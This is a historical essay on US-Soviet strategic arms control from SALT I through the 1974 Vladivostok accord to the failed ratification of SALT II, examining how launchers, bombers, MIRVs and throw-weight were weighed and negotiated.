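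Figures from Barnaby and colleagues show how much the comparison depends on the weight given to each measure. They listed 1,710 launchers and 457 heavy bombers for the United States, and 2,358 launchers (after replacement) and 140 bombers for the Soviet Union. They also estimated the total explosive power of Soviet missiles at about three times the American total. The last row below counts American explosive power as worth 200 launchers, so Soviet explosive power is worth 600. All the weights are invented for illustration.

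| What counts | United States | Soviet Union | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers only | 1,710 | 2,358 | Soviet Union by 648 |
| A bomber counts as one launcher | 2,167 | 2,498 | Soviet Union by 331 |
| A bomber counts as three launchers | 3,081 | 2,778 | United States by 303 |
| The same, plus explosive power | 3,281 | 3,378 | Soviet Union by 97 |

The lead changes hands twice between the first row and the last, although the weapons stay the same. The United States is 648 launchers behind and 317 bombers ahead, so it draws level if a bomber is worth slightly more than two launchers. A bomber could reasonably be valued higher than that, because a B-52 can carry many more weapons than a missile and its crew can turn back. It could also reasonably be valued lower, because it takes hours to arrive and has to get past air defences that a missile flies over.

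Jackson's standard also assigns weights. It requires equal totals of missiles and bombers, so each missile or bomber gets a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. These weights are no more accurate than the other choices, and they treat a missile with ten warheads as equal to a missile with one. Their advantage is that everyone knows them before bargaining starts.

The defenders of offsets can reasonably answer that the two governments don't have to agree on the weights. Suppose Washington has more bombers and values each at three launchers, while Moscow has more launchers and values a bomber at only one. Each government can then consider itself ahead, and both can sign. If the weights were swapped, each could consider itself behind with the same forces. Offsets are therefore easiest to agree on when each side puts a high value on what it already has. Jackson and Semenov, the chief Soviet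 negotiator, instead emphasized the other side's advantages. Jackson stressed Soviet launchers and throw-weight, and Semenov stressed American bases and allied submarines.

A weighted sum also gives the two-thousandth launcher the same value as the first. Senators who believed in sufficiency thought additional launchers should count for almost nothing once a country could be sure of retaliating. They therefore saw hardly any need to compensate the United States for having 648 fewer launchers, unless the Soviet Union found a way to threaten American retaliatory forces with its extra missiles.

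### When the Soviet Union fitted MIRVs

MIRVs offered exactly that. When Barnaby and colleagues met in Geneva at the end of August 1972, there was still no evidence that the Soviet Union had tested one. James Schlesinger, the new defense secretary, announced in August 1973 that it had. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new types of ICBM in 1974, and three of the four had MIRVs. The United States had deployed its first Minuteman IIIs in 1970, so its lead in deployment lasted about four years and ended before the Interim Agreement was halfway through its term.

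Kissinger had foreseen the problem. He told Haig that the United States did "have a problem about Soviet potential for increasing warheads", and that only a ban on MIRVs, which he considered unobtainable, could have solved it.

The Soviet Union had no more missiles than before, but their size now mattered much more, because MIRVs allowed a large missile to carry extra warheads with payload that one huge bomb would have wasted. Soviet throw-weight therefore counted for more in the weighted sum just as the American lead in warheads began to shrink. Nitze had warned Nixon in 1969 that the Soviet Union was bound to master MIRVs and could then put more of them on bigger missiles.

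The change was most serious for missiles in silos. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys, and gains nothing by going first. The Soviet Union had 313 heavy missiles under SALT I, and the United States had 1,054 silos. With one warhead each, the heavy missiles could attack fewer than a third of those silos. With eight each, they would carry 2,504 warheads, enough to aim two at every silo. Nitze feared that an American president who knew such an attack was possible would back down in a crisis, even if Soviet leaders were not planning one.

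Kissinger had relied on limits on silo size to keep this threat small. He told Haig that the size of existing silos would constrain any successor to the SS-11, the main Soviet light missile, and at the 15 June briefing he called the rule against enlarging silos verifiable. But a new missile could still fill more of its silo, and the SS-19 had over 60 per cent more volume than the SS-11 it replaced. American negotiators had proposed limiting missile volume directly, by counting every missile above 79 cubic metres as heavy, but the Soviet side had refused.

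The Heritage Foundation published its paper to discredit the case for SALT II, and used these events to argue that the officials of 1972 had been wrong about almost everything. Laird and others had said the agreement would slow Soviet modernisation, and the paper was right that it did not. But some of the forecasts the paper quoted were narrower. Gerard Smith had told senators that within five years the Soviet Union would have nothing like the ability to destroy 95 per cent of American ICBMs. New missiles entering service in 1974 do not prove him wrong, because destroying a silo also takes great accuracy.

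The administration had also planned for the Soviets to catch up. Kissinger's office calculated that the United States could add nearly 1,000 warheads by fitting MIRVs to the rest of the Minuteman force, and another 1,500 to 2,000 on submarines if it accepted a shorter range. But Schlesinger's forecast of 7,000 Soviet ICBM warheads implied an increase of more than 5,000, and this reserve of up to 3,000 would have covered little more than half of that. The warhead lead was therefore a poor permanent substitute for launchers, as Jackson had said. The argument from sufficiency was stronger, since Soviet MIRVs could threaten silos but not submarines at sea.

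### A five-year agreement

Defenders replied that nobody had offered the warhead lead as a permanent substitute. An offset has to last only as long as the agreement it supports, and official projections showed the United States still well ahead in warheads in 1977, when the Interim Agreement would expire. Kissinger's office expected a new missile submarine to be ready to deploy by then. The missile designed for it, with a range of 4,000 nautical miles, would let American submarines hide in 35 million square miles of ocean instead of 4 million. The B-1 bomber would follow soon after. The Soviet right to extra launchers would run out as these weapons were arriving, which would give Soviet negotiators a reason to offer better terms.

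The two governments quickly started on a replacement. The second round of talks opened in November 1972. In a 1973 briefing published by CVCE (2003), a European history archive, Kissinger said the talks were meant to produce a permanent agreement on offensive weapons.

Nitze thought a temporary agreement would weaken the American position. Once the public believed the arms race was over, Congress would lose interest in paying for new weapons, and Soviet negotiators could wait. He warned David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, that if the terms had become unfavourable by the time the agreement expired, the United States might be unable to negotiate better ones, and a worse arms race could follow.

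He was partly right about the money. Laird had told the Senate that deterrence under SALT I depended on continuing three programmes: the Trident submarine, the B-1 and a system to defend missile silos. By 1977 only Trident was still viable, according to the Heritage Foundation. The agreement specified the Soviet Union's launchers, while part of the American side of the balance consisted of weapons that later presidents and Congresses could cancel. A retrospective defence in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* blames the wider gap in missiles and bombers on "voluntary decisions by successor Administrations", not on SALT.

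One remedy was to write the offset into the agreement. According to a briefing at the Ford Library Museum, American negotiators tried in 1974 to extend the unequal launcher totals in return for a higher American limit on missiles with MIRVs.

### Essential equivalence

In his report of March 1974, Schlesinger offered a middle position that he called "essential equivalence". Under it, the United States did not need to match the Soviet Union in every kind of weapon, and a lead in one area could offset a deficit in another. But it should not let large gaps open in the main factors that make a force effective, such as throw-weight, accuracy and reliability. He cared about appearances as well as fighting power, because other governments would judge the balance by what they could see.

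Unlike Muskie's overall equality, Schlesinger's formula limits the size of each gap. SALT I would fail a rule that neither country could be more than a quarter behind in any major category, because the United States had 27 per cent fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union was about 70 per cent behind in bombers. Schlesinger's formula sets no such percentage, so negotiators still have to decide which gaps are large and which factors are basic. It is less open to abuse than Muskie's list but harder to check than Jackson's totals.

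Jackson's 1972 amendment only advised the president. It set no condition for approving SALT I, and it does not contain the phrase "essential equivalence". Some histories wrongly report that senators refused to approve SALT I without a demand for "essential equivalence" in future agreements.

The difference in wording matters in practice. A treaty might, for example, allow the United States 2,200 missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,400, but give the Americans a higher limit on missiles with MIRVs. A president could defend it as essentially equivalent, since the totals differ by only 8 per cent and the higher MIRV limit makes up for the gap. The same treaty would fall short of what Congress asked for in 1972, because the American total would be lower.

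## How equal ceilings were agreed at Vladivostok, and what they cost

In October 1974 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, was still arguing for a second agreement with unequal totals, in which the Soviet Union would have more launchers and the United States more missiles with MIRVs. Within six weeks Gerald Ford, who had become president when Nixon resigned that August, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok and agreed to the same totals for both countries. Ford got the equality that Congress asked for in 1972. In return he gave up a proposed American lead in MIRVs and a limit on the biggest Soviet missiles.

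### Two years of offers

American negotiators had wanted equal totals since mid-1970, as Kissinger reminded Ford (Kissinger, 1974, *Meeting of the National Security Council*). In the second round of talks, in Geneva, they pressed for equal totals and equal throw-weight. On 14 September 1974, Kissinger admitted to the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, that this approach had made almost no progress (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*). Whenever the Americans asked for equal totals, the Soviets replied that forward-based aircraft would have to count too.

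From about the spring of 1973, Washington also sought limits on MIRVs. In Moscow in March 1974, Kissinger proposed equal throw-weight for land-based missiles with MIRVs and no restriction on MIRVs at sea. Brezhnev refused to consider this. He complained that the Americans wanted to restrain only the technology the Soviet Union was good at, Kissinger told the National Security Council on 7 October (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*).

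Brezhnev offered instead to keep SALT I's unequal launcher totals for three more years, with 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. American officials unanimously rejected this, because the United States would have had to stop its programme at once while the Soviet Union caught up. At the Moscow summit that summer, Nixon proposed extending the launcher totals by two years, to 1979, if the Soviet Union accepted 700 MIRVed missiles to America's 1,100. The Politburo met twice during the talks, and Brezhnev refused. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union could have about 1,000 such missiles by 1980, so under Nixon's proposal it would have had to forgo nearly a third of them.

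### Four options for Ford

For the council's meeting on 18 October, Kissinger reduced the choices to four.

| Option | Missiles and bombers | Missiles with MIRVs | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Equal aggregates | 2,500 each, falling to 2,000 by 1985 | No limit | 300 heavy missiles each |
| B. Equal aggregates and throw-weight | As in A | 4 million pounds of throw-weight each | Total missile throw-weight of 8 million pounds each, falling to 6 million; 500 heavy bombers and heavy missiles each, falling to 250 |
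| C. Compensating asymmetries | US 2,250, falling to 2,000; USSR 2,500, falling to 2,200 | US 1,300; USSR 1,050 | No MIRVs on heavy missiles; heavy bombers and heavy missiles as in B |
| D. Equal rights | By 1985 each side chooses 2,000 or 2,200 | 1,300 for a side that chooses 2,000; 1,050 for a side that chooses 2,200 | As in C, plus 7.5 million pounds and 10,000 warheads on lighter missiles |

According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1974), Kissinger said Option A was more or less what the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted. It was simple and easy to verify, but the Soviet Union could still put MIRVs on up to 1,800 missiles, as many as analysts expected with no agreement. In his notes for Ford, Kissinger concluded that it "could hardly be called arms control". Option B would have forced the Soviet Union to rebuild its forces around smaller missiles. Schlesinger thought it would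 do the most for stability, but Kissinger put the chance of negotiating it at close to zero.

He defended Option C at greatest length, arguing that the extra 200 Soviet missiles would be old ones with single warheads. He said the United States would lose little by accepting a lower total, because it would choose a smaller and better force even without an agreement. He did not believe that Congress, the public or the allies judged the strategic balance only by counting missiles and bombers.

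Option D came from Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who called it "equal rights unequally exercised". Both countries would choose from the same combinations of launchers and MIRVs. Kissinger expected the Americans to take more MIRVs and the Soviets more launchers, which would produce Option C's unequal forces under identical rules. But Schlesinger said he would pick 2,200 launchers for appearances, even though it would slow the American MIRV programme. His answer somewhat undermined the scheme, which assumed that each country would choose according to its military needs.

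Ford had started closer to Kissinger's position than to Schlesinger's. On 7 October Schlesinger argued that beyond 600 or 700 MIRVed missiles, another 300 would add little, and that he would rather have equal launcher totals, which everyone could see. Kissinger replied that, by the same reasoning, a gap of 200 launchers would do little harm. Schlesinger disagreed, because each American launcher was another target a Soviet attacker would have to hit. Ford still said he would gladly defend having fewer launchers on the floor of Congress if he had 300 more MIRVed missiles to point to.

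General David Jones, sitting in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said on 18 October that NATO allies counted tanks and ignored their quality, so they might well judge missiles the same way. He also warned that once the United States had offered to accept a lower total, it would find it hard to go back to demanding an equal one.

After these meetings Ford ordered a proposal that combined the Chiefs' equal totals with some limits on MIRVs, as Kissinger recalled in the December minutes of the National Security Council (1974). Kissinger took the proposal to Moscow later in October. After two bad days he drew Brezhnev aside and told him that American forces would grow if there was no agreement. Brezhnev then offered a limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each country, but he wanted a private letter from Ford promising that the United States would not build its last 200.

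The letter would have let the Soviet Union keep its lead in practice while the public totals were equal. Kissinger thought it would be extremely dangerous at home, and he told Brezhnev that it might not bind the next president, especially if Congress had never heard of it. The Americans proposed to write the difference into the agreement and give it an end date. The United States would stay at 2,200 missiles and bombers until the end of 1983 while the Soviet Union had 2,400, and an American lead in MIRVs would make up for the gap. By 1985 both would be entitled to 2,400, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. This was the American offer when Ford reached Vladivostok.

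### The night of 23 November

Ford opened the talks by telling Brezhnev that he had put off decisions on the defence budget until he saw how the meeting ended, and warned that he would have to decide differently without an agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records him saying that anything other than equivalence would be "politically impossible" in the United States.

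Brezhnev complained that the American position had hardened since October. After a break he sent his generals away and asked Kissinger about unequal limits on both launchers and MIRVs for the whole ten years. Kissinger said he would personally prefer unequal limits on strategic grounds and had already suggested them to Ford. With equal totals, the last 200 American weapons would be old B-52 bombers and old Polaris submarine missiles, which would not be very good. Ford agreed about the substance, but said an unequal agreement could be used against him in the next election and might bring in a government less committed to détente.

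Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, found this one-sided. He said Soviet leaders would also face questions about forward-based aircraft, American bases in Europe, and British and French nuclear weapons. Ford answered by offering to give up the American submarine base at Rota in Spain in 1984.

Soon afterwards Brezhnev left the room. When he came back, he proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each country, with no waiting period and no letter. He said both governments could easily explain this to their own people. His proposal was more equal than the Americans' own offer, which would have left them 200 launchers behind until 1984.

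Kissinger then asked what had become of a limit on Soviet heavy missiles. The two sides had provisionally discussed allowing 180 of them to carry MIRVs. Gromyko replied that this figure belonged with the 200-launcher difference, which the Soviet Union had just given up. His answer is the clearest evidence that equal totals meant losing the heavy-missile limit. The Soviet side had treated the limit as part of a bargain with unequal totals, and withdrew it once the totals were equal.

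Ford offered to drop the limit on heavy missiles if Brezhnev dropped any limit on the weapons that bombers carried. Brezhnev said a bomber with ten missiles could not count as a single weapon, just as nobody could look at six bottles on the table and claim to see only one. They stopped at 12:35 a.m. without settling the issue. At some point the Americans also suggested a limit of 200 heavy missiles with MIRVs. Soviet officials said they had no plans for more, but according to Kissinger their generals would not give up the right to have more.

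### The terms

Kissinger handed the agreed terms to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 10 December. Under the *Aide-Mémoire*, published by the Office of the Historian, the new agreement would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985. Each country could have 2,400 "delivery vehicles", meaning ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers in any mixture. Up to 1,320 of its ICBMs and SLBMs could carry MIRVs. Neither country could build new ICBM silos, and the agreement would keep SALT I's ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones and its rule on enlarging silos. Talks on further limits and possible reductions would start no later than 1980–81.

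| Subject | What the United States had wanted | What the Soviet Union had wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | Equal totals by 1985 | A lead of 200 | 2,400 each |
| Missiles with MIRVs | A lead, at least until 1984 | A smaller American lead, or none | 1,320 each |
| Heavy missiles with MIRVs | At most 180, later 200 | No limit | No separate limit |
| Throw-weight | A limit on missiles | No limit unless bombers counted | No limit |
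| Forward-based systems | Leave out | Withdrawal or compensation | Left out |
| British and French forces | Leave out | Compensation | Left out |
| Weapons on bombers | No limit | Count each missile | Each missile with a range over 600 km counts |

On 2 December Ford told his advisers that the Soviets had received no compensation for forward-based systems or for British and French forces. This was true of the written terms, but Ford had offered to give up the base at Rota, and Brezhnev had said he would be happy to tell his colleagues about it. Kissinger had suggested similar gestures in October, such as giving up the submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland, which he said the United States didn't need anyway.

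The heavy missiles were a bigger concession. A limit of 180 would have kept MIRVs out of 133 of the Soviet Union's 313 heavy silos, or about 1,060 warheads at eight per missile. The net gain to the Soviet Union was smaller, because each heavy missile with MIRVs took the place of a lighter one among the 1,320 missiles allowed to carry them.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how one values the 200 launchers. Kissinger thought they had almost no military value, so by his reckoning the United States gave up a useful limit for the sake of appearances. Schlesinger valued equal totals far more, but he was also the official most worried about large Soviet missiles with MIRVs, and the agreement did not limit their throw-weight.

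### Ceilings near the larger force

In October Kissinger had estimated that the United States planned to have about 2,000 missiles and bombers in the 1980s and that the Soviet Union would probably have about 2,500. A shared ceiling of 2,000 would have made the Soviet Union give up 500 and the United States none. At 2,500, neither would have given up anything. The agreed ceiling of 2,400 meant the Soviet Union had to give up about 100, while the United States could have 400 more than it planned.

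The side with the larger force has little reason to accept a low common ceiling unless the other side can credibly threaten to build up. Kissinger told Ford that the Soviet total would not come down much further unless Moscow could see an American build-up under way. Ford did not think Congress would pay for one. It had just cut $4.7 billion from his defence request, and he expected the next Congress to be worse.

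The MIRV ceiling was just as comfortable for the United States. It planned to put MIRVs on 736 submarine missiles and 550 land-based ones, a total of 1,286, which was 34 below the limit of 1,320. How much the ceiling constrained the Soviet Union depends on the forecast. The limit was 480 below the 1,800 that analysts thought possible without an agreement, but Carl Duckett of the CIA had firm evidence for only 610 missiles with MIRVs, less than half the number allowed. The agreement did not limit warheads, and Schlesinger had warned that the Soviet Union had enough throw-weight for 15,000.

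Equal ceilings also gave the United States a new reason to spend. Senator Ervin had been content with a right to match the Soviet Union, even if it went unused, but Ford and his advisers were not. Ford said they would have to fight to keep American forces up to the agreed level, and Kissinger warned that if Congress refused, the result would be "perceived inferiority". Schlesinger had estimated in October that the United States could reach 2,600 for about a billion dollars a year by keeping old bombers and Polaris missiles. Under an unequal agreement, the country would not have had to maintain weapons that Kissinger considered second-rate.

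Critics attacked the agreement from both sides. Disarmament advocates objected that the limits were high enough for the arms race to continue beneath them. The Wall Street Journal published an editorial titled "Whose Triumph?", and Schlesinger told Ford that Jackson's camp was feeding the criticism. The new ceilings were far above the American level and throw-weight had no limit, so Jackson's complaints followed from his 1972 arguments.

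Ford answered that the ceiling was below even the lowest intelligence estimate of what the Soviet Union would otherwise build, and that the United States could deploy bigger missiles of its own if it wanted more throw-weight. Schlesinger and Kissinger both said that the new totals were below those of SALT I, but this is true only if one adds about 150 Soviet bombers to the 2,358 missile launchers that SALT I allowed.

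Kissinger also argued that a ceiling of 2,200 would have made no difference, because both countries had overkill at any level. Schlesinger asked him not to say this in public while they were trying to get the defence budget passed. The argument was also awkward for anyone defending equal totals. If 200 launchers didn't matter in the ceiling, they didn't matter in the gap between the two forces either, and the United States had just made concessions to close that gap.

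### How much did the amendment matter?

The agreement satisfied the wording of Jackson's amendment, but that does not show that the amendment caused it. American negotiators were asking for equal totals two years before the Senate debated them. Schlesinger did cite the amendment on 7 October, telling Ford that it "requires equal numbers", although it was only advisory. He and the Joint Chiefs also wanted equal numbers because they worried about how other governments would see the balance, and Schlesinger did not want to bind an administration eleven years later to a lower total.

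The amendment also did not stop two presidents from offering unequal terms. In 1974 Nixon proposed extending the Soviet lead in launchers to 1979, and Ford was prepared to accept a smaller lead until 1984. Nixon's offer may not have broken even the spirit of the amendment, because the amendment was about a future treaty and he only wanted to extend a temporary agreement. But Ford's offer would have given the United States a lower limit for more than six years of the agreement Congress had in mind.

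So the amendment may help to explain why Ford refused to give up equal totals at Vladivostok, but not why the United States asked for them. His secretary of state preferred an unequal deal, and Ford himself thought one made sense. But the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. In 1972, 56 senators had voted for Jackson's standard. Even if the other 44 had all backed an unequal treaty, Ford would have needed 23 of those 56. Some seats had changed hands by 1974, but the earlier vote gave him a rough count of the opposition.

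Private records suggest that domestic politics did constrain Ford and Kissinger, because they were giving up terms that both had favoured in Washington. The Pentagon probably mattered most, since the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs were on record for equal totals and Jackson could have called them as witnesses against any other kind of treaty. Kissinger's own statements are weaker evidence, because negotiators often exaggerate their troubles at home to get better terms. In October he assured Ford that Congress did not have such a simple view of the strategic balance, but in November he told Brezhnev that an unequal arrangement was impossible for domestic reasons.

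Brezhnev also had to agree, and no American law could make him. Kissinger thought Brezhnev was somewhat afraid of an arms race and wanted a good start with a president who might serve six years. William Colby, the CIA director, had predicted in September that Soviet leaders would try to shore up détente if they thought it was in danger. These are American guesses about Soviet motives. The terms support a simpler explanation, that Brezhnev got a better deal than he had been offered before. He had told Kissinger that the American lead in warheads denied him the appearance of equality. In the summer Nixon had offered him a limit on MIRVed missiles 400 below the American one. At Vladivostok he got an equal limit and kept his heavy missiles.

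### What counts as one

Brezhnev's objection about the bottles led to the most troublesome clause in the agreement. A heavy bomber counted as one delivery vehicle if it carried bombs or missiles with a range of up to 600 kilometres. If it carried missiles with a longer range, each of those missiles counted as one. Kissinger was pleased because he had hoped to protect only the short-range missile meant for the B-1, the new American bomber.

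The two governments did not specify which kind of missile the clause covered. A ballistic missile burns its fuel quickly and then coasts to its target along a high arc, while a cruise missile flies there under power like a small aircraft. American officials later maintained that the clause covered only ballistic missiles, and Soviet officials that it covered both.

The United States planned to build 240 B-1 bombers. If each carried ten long-range cruise missiles, they would count as 240 delivery vehicles under the American reading and 2,400 under the Soviet one. The Soviet count would use up the entire American allowance, leaving none for missiles in silos or on submarines.

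The records from 1974 fit the Soviet reading somewhat better. Brezhnev complained about the number of missiles on an aircraft, without distinguishing between types. On 2 December Ford told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that under the clause anything with a range above 600 kilometres would count and anything below it would not. He mentioned no exception for cruise missiles, although Brown had told him in September that the United States was developing an air-launched cruise missile.

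The Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, caused a similar quarrel. The agreement covered "heavy bombers" without defining the term. Moscow intended the Backfire mainly for Europe and Asia, but the CIA thought it could also reach the United States. The CIA also thought it could add as many as 250 delivery vehicles to the Soviet total by 1985. Schlesinger had included about 150 Backfires in his figures for Soviet forces. Kissinger thought the Backfire was closer to the FB-111, a smaller American bomber, than to the B-1.

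Ford and Brezhnev had hoped to sign a treaty in 1975. When Ford left office in January 1977, their governments still accepted the ceiling of 2,400 but had not agreed whether cruise missiles and Backfire bombers counted toward it.

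## Whether equal totals satisfied the Senate: SALT II to New START

In March 1977, two months after Jimmy Carter became president, his administration proposed much deeper cuts than the Vladivostok terms, with a fallback that kept the Vladivostok ceilings and left the Backfire and cruise missiles for later talks. The Soviet government rejected both proposals as inconsistent with the 1974 accord, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set the same ceilings for both countries, but Carter still could not count on the two-thirds of the Senate he needed.

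### Ceilings within ceilings

SALT II set a combined limit of 2,400 on ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. It also set three nested sublimits within that total. The table compares the limits with the forces the two governments declared on the day of signature, as given in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

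| Ceiling for each country | What it covered | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, then 2,250 | All ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |

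A country that used every allowance would have 820 ICBMs with MIRVs, 380 SLBMs with MIRVs, 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and 930 older missiles and ordinary bombers. It could replace some of the ICBMs with more MIRVed SLBMs, but it could not replace SLBMs with more MIRVed ICBMs. The sublimits therefore pushed both countries away from the weapons that most threatened missile silos.

John Lehman, a former deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that the treaty limited the United States to 120 bombers with cruise missiles. That was true only if the United States also deployed all 1,200 missiles with MIRVs that the treaty allowed. With the 1,046 it had in 1979, it could have equipped 274 bombers with cruise missiles.

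Satellites still could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators adopted a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted as having them, whatever was inside. The two governments agreed to count every silo at the Soviet missile fields of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk this way. The rule sometimes overstated a country's forces, but it could be applied without opening any missiles.

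The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each missile. Neither country could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. Each could introduce one new type of light ICBM, carrying no more than ten warheads.

SALT II did not set an equal ceiling on heavy missiles. It defined a missile as heavy if it exceeded the Soviet SS-19 in launch-weight or throw-weight, so the SS-19 counted as light. Neither country could build new heavy launchers or convert light launchers into heavy ones. That left the Soviet Union with 308 heavy launchers and the United States with none.

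### Equal totals, unequal rights

SALT II's totals and its three sublimits met the request that Congress had made in 1972. Jackson had a better case on heavy missiles. He had asked for freedom to mix weapons within equal totals, not for equality in every weapon, so by his own account the United States did not have to own 308 heavy missiles. But SALT II gave the Soviet Union more of that freedom, because it could include 308 heavy missiles among its 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, while the United States was forbidden to build any.

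Jackson also objected that the total excluded the Backfire bomber. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and promised to build no more than 30 a year. Croker (1980), in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, judged that the bomber was not a major issue in SALT II, but was one of the treaty opponents' favourite issues.

Other critics argued that the treaty limited the wrong things. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a collection of quotations from both sides that opponents compiled, includes Paul Nitze's forecast for 1978 to 1985. He expected Soviet warheads to double while American warheads increased by half. He also expected the Soviet ability to destroy silos to grow tenfold and the American ability fourfold.

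These growth rates do not show who would be ahead. In 1972 Symington had quoted a projection of 10,000 American warheads and about 4,000 Soviet ones. Nitze's rates would raise those totals to 15,000 and about 8,000, still a large American lead. His figures for attacks on silos were more worrying, because they related to the danger of a first strike.

Opponents took the argument to the public in *The SALT Syndrome*, a film by the American Security Council, a foundation that favoured a stronger military. Television stations showed it more than 500 times. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting holds an excerpt under the title *The United States and SALT* (1979). In it, one speaker praises the treaty's equal ceilings and another replies that the treaty fails the 1972 Jackson standard. The narrator says the treaty "only appears to be equal". The film also includes Jackson's charge of "appeasement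 in its purest form", from a speech he gave shortly before the signing.

Jackson's side now had to explain why equal numbers did not amount to parity, whereas in 1972 the defenders of SALT I had to explain why unequal numbers did. Throw-weight and silo-killing power are hard to explain to voters, but 308 Soviet heavy missiles against zero American ones is easy to understand. This may be one reason the heavy missiles mattered so much in the debate.

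### The administration's answer

Carter's officials replied that equal ceilings would require larger cuts from the Soviet Union. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, pointed out that it would have to eliminate more than 250 missiles and bombers, about a tenth of its force. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, said the 2,250 ceiling was above the American level. The declared American total was 33 above the ceiling, but the treaty's count included aircraft in storage, which Vance had probably left out.

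Edward Luttwak, a military analyst, answered that the Soviet Union would scrap only primitive missiles and decrepit bombers. He was probably right about their quality. Defenders of the treaty could still compare its ceilings with what the Soviet Union might build without it, although on this the two sides were far apart:

| Soviet forces in 1985 | Ceiling under SALT II | Administration's forecast without it | Lehman's forecast without it |
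|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 2,250 | 3,000 | about 2,450–2,550 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | up to 1,700 | about 1,200 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 | over 1,100 | no more than 900 |

Lehman estimated that the treaty would prevent very little. He expected Soviet defence spending to take the same share of national output with or without the treaty, and thought the treaty allowed everything this spending could buy. Van Cleave had the same dispute with the Nixon administration in 1972, and senators could not check the forecasts before voting in either case.

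The administration had a stronger answer on heavy missiles. The treaty let a new light ICBM, such as the planned American MX, carry up to ten warheads, the most any ICBM had carried in tests up to May 1979. Soviet heavy missiles had enough payload for more than ten each, but the treaty barred the Soviet Union from adding them. Jackson had worried since 1972 that throw-weight would let the Soviet force grow, and the cap on warheads dealt with much of that worry while the treaty lasted. American ICBM silos were still not safe, because 308 heavy missiles with ten warheads each could aim nearly three at every silo.

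Officials also promised senators new weapons. Vance listed the Trident submarine, the MX missile and cruise missiles for the B-52, all of which the treaty allowed. Leslie Gelb, who ran the State Department's bureau of politico-military affairs, expected spending on strategic forces to rise by 50 to 60 per cent without the treaty and by 20 to 40 per cent even with it, though some supporters of arms control had hoped for savings.

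### What the committees concluded

Frank Church, one of Jackson's opponents in 1972, now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Treaty opponents on the committee wanted amendments that would force the administration to renegotiate. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, advised against this in the committee's hearings, published as *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). He said the Soviet government would at best reopen points already settled in America's favour and at worst refuse to talk.

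Other critics thought the treaty did too little. At the first hearings, administration officials told liberals that Soviet resistance had prevented deeper cuts, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*. On 1 November the committee unanimously accepted a declaration by Senator George McGovern of South Dakota that called for larger reductions in the next round, as the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) reported. This kind of declaration did not change the treaty, so it caused no difficulty with Moscow.

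By then Church had eight reliable votes out of fifteen, enough to stop a Backfire amendment that might have killed the treaty, according to a newspaper report, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*. On 9 November the committee recommended approval by 9 to 6, a smaller share than the two-thirds the treaty would need in the full Senate.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on whether the United States could detect cheating contained evidence for both supporters and opponents of the treaty. The committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in the treaty and to continue nearly all its concealment practices, but it also found that the treaty made monitoring easier. The White House (1979) cited the second finding as proof that the treaty was adequately verifiable.

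Jackson sat on the Armed Services Committee, which was the most hostile to the treaty. On 20 December the committee reported that the treaty as negotiated "is not in the national security interests of the United States", as quoted by the National Archives. Ten members voted for the report, none voted against it and seven abstained. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks before turning against the treaty, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny* that the committee wanted more than a dozen errors corrected first. He estimated that the treaty had about 55 votes in the full Senate.

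Rowny was an opponent giving a rough figure from memory, but there is other evidence that the treaty was in trouble. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979) shows that on 17 December Carter was still replying to 19 senators who had written with questions about the terms and the military balance. If all 100 senators voted, 34 opponents were enough to block a treaty. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the majority leader, supported SALT II but did not expect a final vote until well into 1980, according to another newspaper report, *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*.

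Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate, and the Senate never voted. The invasion ended the effort, but SALT II may well have failed anyway.

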